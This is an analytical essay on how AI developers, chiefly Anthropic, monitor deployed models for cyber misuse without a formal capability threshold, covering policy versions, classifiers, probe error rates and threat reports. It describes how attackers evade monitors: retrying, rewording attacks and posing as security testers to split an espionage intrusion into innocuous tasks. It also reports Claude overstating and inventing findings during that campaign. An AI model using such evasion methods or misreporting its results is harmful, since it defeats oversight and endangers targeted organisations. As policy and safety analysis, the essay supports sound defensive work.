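# Monitoring AI models for cyber misuse without a formal capability threshold

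## What cyber-misuse monitoring is and what a capability threshold does

Cyber-misuse monitoring is when AI companies watch how people use their deployed models and act against those who use them for hacking. Cyber misuse means using a model to prepare or carry out unauthorised or destructive acts against computer systems, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a company's network. Some companies tie this monitoring to a capability threshold, which is a level of model ability set in advance in the company's safety policy. When a model reaches that level, it triggers specified safeguards. Other companies monitor without a threshold. The main example is Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, whose safety policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated research but none for cyber attacks.

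Monitoring has drawbacks for users because automated systems, and sometimes people, read what they write, and the model will not help some of them with legitimate work. If no stated level of danger requires a safeguard, what justifies it, and who can check that it is good enough?

### The if-then design

A capability threshold is part of an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a commitment under which, if a model can do X, the developer must delay release, or even further development, until mitigations Y are in place. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure that ordinary customers could not easily get that help from it.

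Part of the appeal of a capability threshold is political. Someone who expects the dangerous ability next year and someone who never expects it can both commit to one, because the second person thinks they are agreeing to little more than some testing. The added precautions also apply only to models that have the ability. The commitment gives testers a specific ability to test for, but nobody can responsibly run the ideal experiment, which would give novices the model and see whether they could make the weapon. Testers use easier tasks instead, and a company can leave a safety margin by acting when the results suggest that a model is near the threshold.

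Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a capability threshold determines when the company must raise its protections, and its required safeguards set the standard those protections must meet. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) protections against both misuse and theft. If the company could not show that a model fell sufficiently far below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

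A capability threshold lets outsiders check whether the model has reached the specified level and whether the safeguards meet the required standard. Lawmakers have taken up the idea, though they leave the choice of level to the companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by the non-profit METR, quotes two such texts. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The European Union's Code of Practice asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it compared, but safeguards on deployed models in all twelve. Companies quite often promise safeguards without saying what level of ability would require them, so Anthropic's treatment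 of cyber risk is less unusual than it first looks.

Thresholds have also proved hard to check. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it admitted that preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high either. The company now argues its case in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months and has outside experts review in certain circumstances. Readers have to assess that argument instead of comparing the model with a preset threshold. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic concedes that people may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

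A company without a cyber threshold still has a reason to monitor, because its usage policy bans hacking no matter how capable the model is. Even the baseline standard in version 2.2, which applied to models below every threshold, included usage policy enforcement and automated detection. I think this justifies some monitoring, but it doesn't settle how much, or how many honest users a company may reasonably block.

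### Where monitoring acts

Monitoring acts at three points: during an exchange, on stored exchanges afterwards, and in investigations of accounts.

Real-time monitoring happens during the exchange, when the company can still stop the answer. It usually uses a classifier, an automated system that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are themselves Claude models, prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations, with several running at once. A classifier can also rescore an answer as the model generates it, so the company can block the answer before it is finished. Such monitoring is constrained by the computation, and possibly delay, that every check adds, and Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes).

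Offline monitoring works on stored exchanges, so the company can examine them more closely without making the user wait. Under an October 2024 plan that is still on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), a small model scans the traffic and a stronger one examines anything that looks suspicious. This is a form of cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute passes only the uncertain cases to one that needs more. In its May 2025 report on safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, Anthropic said it used offline classifiers more powerful than its real-time ones to look for jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards).

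Offline monitoring can also be stateful, meaning it combines evidence from many requests, sessions or accounts. Twenty requests that each look like routine programming may look suspicious when viewed together. To look for possible cyber misuse, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together.

Account investigations start from such patterns. Anthropic's investigators compare an account's activity with typical use, look for unusual spikes, and check their findings against outside evidence such as industry reports and public code repositories. They also watch social media and hacker forums. They can follow up suspicions that no single request would support, but by the time they do, the user may have had the model's answers for some time.

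A company's options depend on when it notices suspected misuse. During the exchange, it can block the answer, reroute the request to a weaker model, or add instructions that steer the model's response. Afterwards, it can log the exchange for later study, warn the user, ban the account, or report the incident to the authorities. The harm from a mistake varies greatly between these measures. Wrongly logging a request somewhat reduces its author's privacy, whereas wrongly banning an account may stop a security team in the middle of an emergency, so a company has reason to want much stronger evidence for a ban than for a log entry.

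Monitoring an exchange for misuse after it has ended requires a record of it. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted security professionals access to its models with fewer blocks, requires data retention so that the company can monitor for misuse, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). As an exception, organisations that Anthropic had already approved to use its Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 models without data retention may join the program without it until a system is available that lets eligible companies keep the records in cloud storage they control.

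### Why cyber is harder than most misuse

A task is dual use when it serves both attackers and defenders, as much of the daily work in computer security does. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the ability that helps a security team find and fix vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let intruders in, also helps criminals exploit them.

In a penetration test, a specialist attacks a network to find out how well it resists. For example, the tester might find a way into a hospital's systems, gain administrator rights on one machine and use them to reach others. This is a security assessment if the hospital hired the tester and a crime if it did not, but the commands may be identical. The code doesn't show whether the tester has a contract, and anyone can claim to have one. In explaining the classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic classes such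 work as high-risk dual use and reduces the difference to one question: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Because Anthropic could not yet answer that question well enough, it expected to block these requests on Fable 5 for everyone.

Anthropic later tested how its safeguards treat users with different levels of authorisation, Help Net Security reports. Under each setting, Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten challenges from CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multistage cyber operations. The ordinary safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The settings for verified defenders blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. The settings for authorised penetration testers blocked none, and the model completed 34. Only the assumed standing of the user changed between settings. No impostors took part, so the trial doesn't show how well the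 vetting keeps attackers out.

The balance between harmful and defensive uses is easier to judge for biological weapons. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect better defences to offset the capabilities covered by its weapons threshold. It set no threshold for capabilities such as cyber operations, partly because defenders might use them too. Defenders now do so on a large scale through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. By the company's count, these partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026. A monitor that blocked all vulnerability finding would have stopped this work too.

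Harmful requests also resemble ordinary programming, one of the most common uses of these models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses cyber attacks as its test case because the harmful prompts look very similar to valuable defensive requests and somewhat similar to everyday coding, which makes them hard to catch without also blocking legitimate requests.

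### Error rates, and attackers who react

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful requests that it misses. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both rates for a probe, a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations instead of its text. The probe they selected for further study flagged 0.7% of harmless coding requests and 6.71% of harmless questions about security, and it missed 8.58% of short attack requests.

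Because harmful requests are rare, even a false positive rate of 0.7% can mean that most flags are wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is an attack and the rest are ordinary coding. Out of a million requests, the probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks but also flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so roughly one flag in 80 would be right. For this reason, the researchers gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks when they chose the score at which their probes would raise a flag.

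A company can also move the cutoff the other way. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin catches more attacks but also blocks more honest users. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reports that users of the company's coding tool filed more than 30 complaints in April 2026 about blocks on seemingly harmless content, including teaching material on security. Complaints are a poor measure of the false positive rate because nobody outside the company knows how many harmless requests went through.

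A deeper problem with the false negative rate is that researchers measure it on a fixed set of attacks written in advance, while real attackers can send different ones and adapt to what the monitor catches. The simplest adaptation is to try again. If a monitor misses each attempt with probability $m$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts gets through is $1-(1-m)^n$. At the probe's 8.58% miss rate, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is about 59%. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each block should do better than this, while a company that counts the blocks on an account may ban it before the tenth attempt.

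Rewording attacks weakens the monitor more than repeating them does. Kramár and colleagues had a language model reword each attack in a test set and used an automated check to confirm that the answers were still harmful. The share of attacks the probe missed rose from 8.58% to 42.46%. They also tested a full language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a classifier. It missed the same 8.58% of the original short attacks as the probe, but 20.65% of the reworded ones. The probe did better on attacks disguised with publicly known jailbreaks, missing 2.41% to Flash's 8.74%. Which monitor is better therefore depends on what attackers do next, which a fixed test set cannot include.

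The reworded attacks were not a hard test either, because the language model reworded each one without any feedback from the monitor. The researchers say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

The alternative to a fixed score is to have people attack the safeguards and see whether they get through. The Carnegie Endowment paper describes a dedicated team, perhaps from outside the company, that certifies the safeguards as sufficient only if it fails to break them. The team still needs to know how much effort counts as a fair trial and what counts as a break. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy gave at least a rough answer for chemical and biological weapons by requiring the company to assess whether its safeguards were robust to persistent attempts at misuse. The policy set no such requirement for cyber operations.

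## Anthropic's safety policy and its missing cyber threshold

Anthropic published nine versions of its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and July 2026. Version 2.2 had no cyber threshold but committed the company to keep studying cyber risks. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

### The cyber entry in version 2.2

In version 2.2 of its safety policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic kept a separate list of capabilities that might need more than its baseline safeguards but for which it could not yet name a threshold. The list had one item, "Cyber Operations", which meant the ability to automate sophisticated destructive attacks or make them significantly more effective. The examples were finding chains of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker), developing complex malware, and running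 large network intrusions that are hard to detect.

The cyber entry resembles the weapons threshold in the same document, which is also an ability to "significantly help" someone do something. But the weapons threshold specifies who gets the help (people with basic technical training), and the cyber entry does not. A model that saves an intelligence service a week of work and one that lets a teenager shut down a hospital both make an attack more effective, but they call for very different safeguards. Because the entry didn't distinguish between such cases, a tester could not have used it to decide whether a model passed.

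Anthropic gave two reasons for stopping there. It did not yet know what level of ability should require stronger safeguards or what those safeguards should be. It also thought that, by the time models reached that level, there might be evidence that stronger safeguards were unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same ability.

The second reason is weaker for monitoring than for blocking. Defenders lose a useful tool if a company blocks all requests to find vulnerabilities, but they lose only some privacy if it analyses stored exchanges and investigates suspicious accounts. How much the tool helps defenders is also uncertain, because a software maker that finds a flaw still has to write a fix, test it and get its customers to install it, while an attacker needs only one customer who hasn't installed it.

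Instead of setting a threshold, Anthropic promised to assess cyber capabilities on an ongoing basis. It would consult specialists on how its models could help attackers and defenders, test the models, and report notable results alongside those for other capabilities. It hoped to publish updates about every six months. The tests could come before or after release, whereas for weapons and automated research the company could release a model only if it was far enough below the threshold or had the stronger safeguards. If a cyber test came after release, the company could at most respond by tightening the safeguards on a model that customers already had.

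Anthropic also said it would consider tiered access, in which vetted users get more than the public does, and phased deployment, in which a few users get a model before everyone else. It later did both, though no threshold required either. It released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations at first, and its Cyber Verification Program now has three tiers. According to Help Net Security, these are for defenders, authorised penetration testers, and a small group of organisations that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews that last group's applications together with the US government.

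### The omission in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a table of four thresholds and no list of capabilities under investigation. The same four areas remain in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026:

- producing known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- producing novel chemical or biological weapons
- misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, meaning systems with enough access and independence that they could carry out serious sabotage
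- automated research in fields such as weapons development and AI itself

The documents where one would expect Anthropic to explain why it left out cyber don't give a reason. The changelog in version 3.4 calls version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement for the reasoning. In the announcement, Anthropic explains at length why it gave up other commitments but doesn't discuss cyber misuse. Anthropic's public log of policy versions links to the same announcement in its entry for version 3.0.

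In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund noticed that the policy had dropped its references to cyber operations. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to consider such risks unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. This is a guess, but the policy's definition of "catastrophic" gives it some support. Version 3.4 uses the word for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A ransomware attack that closed 50 hospitals would be terrible but would fall well short of that definition.

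Outside its safety policy, Anthropic has treated cyber attacks as a graver risk. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026) describes a bill, revealed by Politico, that Anthropic drafted for the US Congress. The bill would let the government block a model's release if it posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. People who had read the text said that the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a model escaping its developers' control, or a cyber attack. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, also groups cyber attacks with biological weapons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that whether someone can misuse a model for either depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

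These statements don't refute Williams and Freund's guess, because $1 billion in damage is far less than destabilising global systems. Anthropic could consistently believe that a cyber attack might be bad enough for a court to stop a release but not bad enough for its own policy. However, it has not said that this is its view. In version 2.2, it said that the ongoing assessment was meant to determine the threshold and safeguards for a future version. Five versions have followed, with neither a cyber threshold nor an announcement that the assessment had found one unnecessary.

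The rewrite also removed version 2.2's baseline standard for all models, which required basic enforcement and detection, and a bug bounty (payments to outsiders who find flaws) for universal jailbreaks. Version 3.4 has no such general standard. Its commitments to protect against misuse are tied to particular thresholds, and the company leaves other harms to its usage policy and other work. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing protections, but the scaling policy no longer requires even the baseline ones for cyber misuse.

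Version 3.4 may still cover catastrophic cyber attacks indirectly. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate or dramatically speed up research, a developer make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This wording is not limited to weapons, so a catastrophic cyber attack should count. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared the research threshold met in a stock market filing of 10 November 2026, based on the models it expected to build. But the recommendation is addressed to the whole industry, and Anthropic says that it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own. An argument about catastrophic harm would also largely leave out smaller attacks, such as the extortion of a single hospital.

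### What the law adds

Anthropic might also set a cyber threshold in a document other than its scaling policy, which is voluntary. In a footnote to version 3.4, the company says that where laws such as California's SB 53 define catastrophic risk with specific thresholds, it addresses them in separate compliance frameworks. When it announced version 3.0, it named one of these, the Frontier Compliance Framework, as part of its response to SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (a similar state law) and the European Union's Code of Practice.

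Anthropic's scaling policy has no formal cyber threshold, but its compliance framework might. The framework would contain one if it applies the European code's risk tiers to cyber attacks. Neither version 3.4 nor the announcement specifies which risks the framework grades.

A threshold in a legal document could still differ in kind from a capability threshold. Infobae reports that SB 53 uses the same figures as Anthropic's draft bill, 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which are amounts of harm. Turning them into a capability threshold requires working out what a model must be able to do before harm on that scale becomes likely, a question that version 2.2 left open. The answer depends on the attacker's skill, the target's defences and how quickly the victims recover, as well as on the model.

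Companies also choose the levels themselves, so a company could comply by setting a cyber tier so high that it never applies. Anthropic has faced this problem with its draft bill, which critics said would make it too hard to block a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that it was probably time to revisit the figure of 50 deaths, and said that the bar could not be so high that nobody ever used the power to block a model.

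Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, has criticised the compliance framework as weaker than the scaling policy and lacking binding provisions on the models a company uses internally, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The lack of provisions on internal models matters less for cyber misuse by customers, who use released models. Calvin's objection that the draft bill would override state laws such as SB 53 matters more, because this could remove the legal reason for having a compliance framework in California. Cimino promised to rewrite that part of the bill so that states would keep some role.

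Even as drafted, the bill would do little for everyday monitoring. Independent evaluators would inspect the companies and their most advanced models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Department of Commerce. The department could then ask a federal judge to stop the model's distribution. This process is for stopping disasters, and it would not set a limit on how many ordinary intrusions a company's monitor may miss.

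### The case for monitoring without a threshold

People can do a great deal of damage with models that are far below a catastrophic level of capability. If criminals used a model to steal $1 million from each of 1,000 companies, the thefts would total $1 billion, the figure in SB 53, but no single theft would come close to it. An AI developer that started monitoring only when its model could help with a billion-dollar attack might miss all of them.

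This is a good argument for monitoring every model, but a company can monitor all its models for ordinary crime and also set a capability threshold at which it must do more. Anthropic could have treated cyber the way version 2.2 treated weapons, with a baseline for every model and stronger safeguards above the threshold.

A better reason to do without a threshold is that nobody may be able to tell when a model has reached it. For example, after Anthropic's models began to pass most of the quick biology tests, the company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence. The results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were already available by the time such studies ended. If cyber tests are also ambiguous, a company that waits for a clear result will start monitoring too late.

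Cyber tests, however, should hold up better than biological ones. Testers can build a copy of a company's network and see whether the model can break in, but they cannot responsibly run a comparable test with a biological weapon. In the CyScenarioBench trial, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 34 of 50 attempts when no safeguards blocked it, so a stronger model could still score higher. It is harder to decide what score would mean that a model is dangerous outside the test.

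Uncertainty about a test result is also a reason to act as if the model had crossed the threshold, as version 2.2 required for weapons and automated research. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It judged that the model had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but said that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like, so it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

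Monitoring for cyber misuse before anyone has settled how dangerous the models are follows the same reasoning. But with Opus 4.6, Anthropic had already committed to identifying the main risks from misaligned models and explaining how it had dealt with them if the model crossed the threshold. Readers could compare the sabotage report with that requirement. No such requirement exists for cyber, so a company that takes precautions there decides for itself how much is enough.

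Another argument against a single threshold is that harm from hacking comes in degrees, from a fake login page to an attack on a power grid, with no obvious point at which a model turns from safe to dangerous. A threshold would treat a model just below it and a model just above it as very different. Anthropic's safeguards instead vary with the task and the user. Help Net Security reports that anyone may use the generally available models to look for vulnerabilities in source code they own, while the company blocks ransomware deployment in real time even in the tier for authorised penetration testers.

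But the fact that cyber harm comes in degrees is an argument only against having a single threshold. Version 2.2 had two thresholds for weapons, one for helping people with basic training and one for helping state programmes. OpenAI likewise divides cyber ability into levels. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards. Version 2.2 had a similar "checkpoint", which a model would reach when it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. By the time its models reached it, Anthropic was to be at or near a higher standard of security, publish an update on its progress, and begin fuller tests. A cyber checkpoint could have triggered better monitoring and a public report without anyone having to define the point at which harm becomes catastrophic.

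Thresholds can also give a company a reason to understate what its models can do. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one of its justifications for rewriting its policy. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. A company that monitors for cyber misuse whether or not its model has crossed a threshold has less to lose by admitting that the model is good at hacking.

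A company's incentive to hide that its model has crossed a cyber threshold depends on what the threshold would require. If it required only better monitoring, the company would have little reason to hide anything, because monitoring that runs on every model anyway costs no more after the company admits that one has crossed the threshold. The incentive would be much stronger if the threshold required wide blocking, because blocks drive away paying customers. Blocking would still lose customers without a threshold, but the company could avoid this by blocking less, without having to make a doubtful claim about its model's abilities.

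The argument closest to Anthropic's original plan is that monitoring produces the evidence for setting a threshold later. Stored exchanges add to laboratory tests of a model's abilities by showing what attackers ask for, where the model fails them and how this changes when a stronger model comes out. If low-skilled users begin to complete attacks that used to need a specialist, the company has some evidence of which ability matters.

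Monitoring records only the misuse it catches, so the evidence may leave out the most skilled attackers. It also doesn't show what an attacker would have managed without the model, which is needed to measure uplift. Someone also has to use the evidence, but the plan in version 2.2 had no deadline for setting a threshold and did not say what finding would lead to one. An assessment with neither can go on indefinitely or end without anyone having to announce a result.

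### What outsiders can hold the company to

Because the scaling policy has no cyber threshold, it doesn't require Anthropic to start, continue or improve monitoring for cyber misuse. Anthropic does make such commitments for chemical and biological weapons in version 3.4. It promises to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first set it built for this purpose, to maintain access controls and bug bounties, to keep gathering intelligence about jailbreaks, and to publish updates. It may change the details as long as the protection doesn't get weaker.

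The same gap appears in at least one of the company's public goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* list a February 2026 goal to find jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The goal focused on classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and set no such test for the cyber classifiers. Anthropic reported that it had finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers since April. The company judged its own success, but outsiders would at least have known if the deadline had passed without a result.

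Competition may not force an improvement either. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor that adopts a much better safeguard, if this would cost no more than it cost the competitor. Williams and Freund welcome this promise because it supports a "race to the top". But the promise covers only safeguards against the risks that Anthropic prioritises, and cyber misuse is not among the four risks in its table. If OpenAI's cyber safeguards turned out to be much better, Anthropic could reasonably say that the promise did not apply.

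A safeguard that no policy requires is also easy to drop quietly. Anthropic gave no reason when it dropped its promise to assess cyber operations. But a formal threshold offers little protection against this. The weapons threshold in version 2.2 also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, and Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 removed these, also without explanation. They spotted both omissions by comparing two published texts. Nobody outside the company can do this with a classifier, because Anthropic doesn't have to publish changes to the score at which it blocks a request.

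A published threshold lets outsiders judge whether a company has applied it correctly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the non-profit METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, five days before Anthropic declared in a filing that the threshold for automated research had been met. Whether or not the review influenced that decision, METR could point to a published standard that the company might have misapplied. A reviewer of Anthropic's cyber safeguards could find them weak, but could not find that the company had failed to recognise the crossing of a cyber threshold, because its policy has none.

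The same case shows that a published standard can keep changing. Version 3.0 defined the threshold for automated research as the ability to compress two years of earlier AI progress into one. Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July, and it admits that the threshold has been hard to apply. According to Zinner, a company report dated one day before the November declaration said that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the declaration was about where the company's research was heading, but the distinction is easy to miss. A cyber threshold would probably go through similar revisions.

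Anthropic's Risk Reports partly address the worry about unannounced changes. Under version 3.4 of the policy, once the company has described a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to the description or report noteworthy changes, usually in the next Risk Report. If Anthropic described its cyber classifiers there and later made a noteworthy cut to their protection, it would have to disclose the change, though possibly some months afterward.

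The policy doesn't require a Risk Report to describe the cyber classifiers. The reports must cover at least the threats that the policy discusses, which don't include cyber attacks. Anthropic must also publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but the risks named in that rule are again weapons production, misalignment and automated research. The policy allows Anthropic to include cyber misuse in one report and leave it out of the next.

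Outside review is similarly limited. Version 3.4 requires it only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version also omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk. Neither condition depends on a model's hacking ability. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, can request a review in other cases. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but it doesn't assess how good the safeguards are.

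Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework" until outside review becomes normal. METR's review suggests that outside review can be more than a formality. METR saw a private version of the report and a good deal of other unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the published review, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic on one important point. However, the review covered automated research. A similar review of cyber safeguards would require Anthropic to share how often its classifiers miss attacks and how often they block honest users.

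Anthropic could commit to publishing such figures without first deciding where to put a threshold. Its own table has a precedent in the threshold for misaligned systems, which is vague because it applies as soon as serious sabotage becomes plausible. In return, Anthropic mostly promises disclosure. Its Risk Reports will describe the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring practices and the level of risk. Accordingly, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has an appendix on how the company monitors the internal use of its models, which covers how it evaluated the monitoring and the monitoring's limitations. A similar entry for cyber would give outsiders regular figures to compare, and they would notice if the figures stopped appearing, though it would not settle how good the monitoring has to be.

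## The 2025 espionage campaign and what account investigations catch

Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's cyber monitoring comes from the company's own reports on attackers it has caught. The best known describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 through monitoring that no cyber threshold required. The company disclosed the campaign two months later.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

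Anthropic calls the group behind the campaign GTG-1002 (short for "Generative Threat Group", its label for people it has seen abusing AI) and says the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

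The attackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The system split each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to several instances of Claude. Human operators chose the targets. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The operators mostly approved major steps, such as moving from studying a network to breaking into it, and decided which data to take. Anthropic estimates Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

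Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The attackers got past this by posing as employees of genuine security firms doing defensive tests, and each task looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak the system sent thousands of requests, several a second, far faster than anyone could type. Anthropic doesn't say which of its monitors detected the attack, but the pattern of activity seems to have triggered the detection.

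The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then the group had stolen data. At one technology company, it had Claude search the databases and pick out proprietary information. Anthropic also found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams once it had collected what it wanted.

Those handovers limit what a ban can do. A ban stops the attacker from using Claude, but it doesn't cut off access to the victim's network. Only the victim can do that, so warning the victim early may prevent more harm than the ban.

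Anthropic gives no date for the first intrusion, so outsiders can't tell how long the group operated before anyone noticed. Apart from any monitoring, Claude's errors also hindered the group. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. This obstacle will shrink as models become more reliable.

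Afterwards, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to catch autonomous attacks early. It did not have to wait for a cyber threshold to make these changes, but they still came after the theft.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise for GTG-1002. These technical traces, such as network addresses and file names, let other organisations search their own records for the same intruder. Without them, a company that suspected it was one of the 30 targets could not use Anthropic's report to check. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) says that independent researchers disputed the disclosure because it lacked these indicators, and that only Anthropic's own monitoring had detected the activity. Anthropic also attributed the campaign to the Chinese state without setting out the evidence.

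The missing indicators are a reason to be cautious about the campaign's details, since readers have only Anthropic's word for them. I don't think the omission is a good reason to doubt that the campaign happened, because Anthropic says it notified victims and authorities, who could have contradicted it.

The 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret even if Anthropic's data are right, because the company doesn't define a unit of tactical work. It inferred the figure from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. In one of the report's two examples, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude works for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in these examples is between about 1% and 14%, but the human share of important decisions would be much larger, because people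 chose the targets and approved the break-ins.

A high request rate also doesn't show more than that software was sending the requests. Attackers used automated scanners long before language models existed, and GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source testing tools. Counting the tasks Claude performed doesn't show how much the same people would have achieved with those tools alone.

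Anthropic has since shared more technical details, and its next threat report included indicators for most of the cyber groups it named. One case in that report also has some outside support, because Microsoft had published its own account of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributed to a Russian group.

### The cyber cases of 2026

The GTG-1002 report is one of a series by Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates misuse of Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), published that August, had already described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware made with AI, and a large extortion operation run with Claude Code. The next report after GTG-1002, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out ten months later, in September, and covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August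 2026. Its cyber operations section names six groups.

| Group | Who they were, according to Anthropic | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian spies, consistent with the group known as Midnight Blizzard | Took mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective | Took over a terabyte from a technology provider; reached the data of about 200 customers of a software company |
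| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations; stole student data; found unknown flaws in a major security product |
| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal | Stole an AI vendor's keys, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days |
| GTG-50021 | A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group | Sold fake access to Claude and stole the buyers' account credentials |
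| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | Got inside at least 14 of 42 political and media targets; published a tool for looking up people by name |

Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case, but most of these groups had done serious damage by then. The ShinyHunters affiliates once went from a single stolen token (a digital pass) to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An investigation that takes days may protect later victims, but stopping an intrusion that fast requires real-time monitoring, such as the probes Anthropic added in 2026.

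Anthropic doesn't say how it first found most of these groups. Its *Threat Intelligence* page lists the company's detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources, but doesn't give the number of cases that come from each. The September report gives more detail in its section on influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. Two of the nine cases there began with outside tips, one from researchers who track Russia's Wagner Group and one from OpenAI. The same information about the cyber cases would help readers judge how much Anthropic's own monitors catch.

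All the cyber cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and points to their stronger safeguards. The safeguards may well have deterred attackers, but Anthropic may also have missed some attackers, and fewer people could misuse Mythos while early access was restricted.

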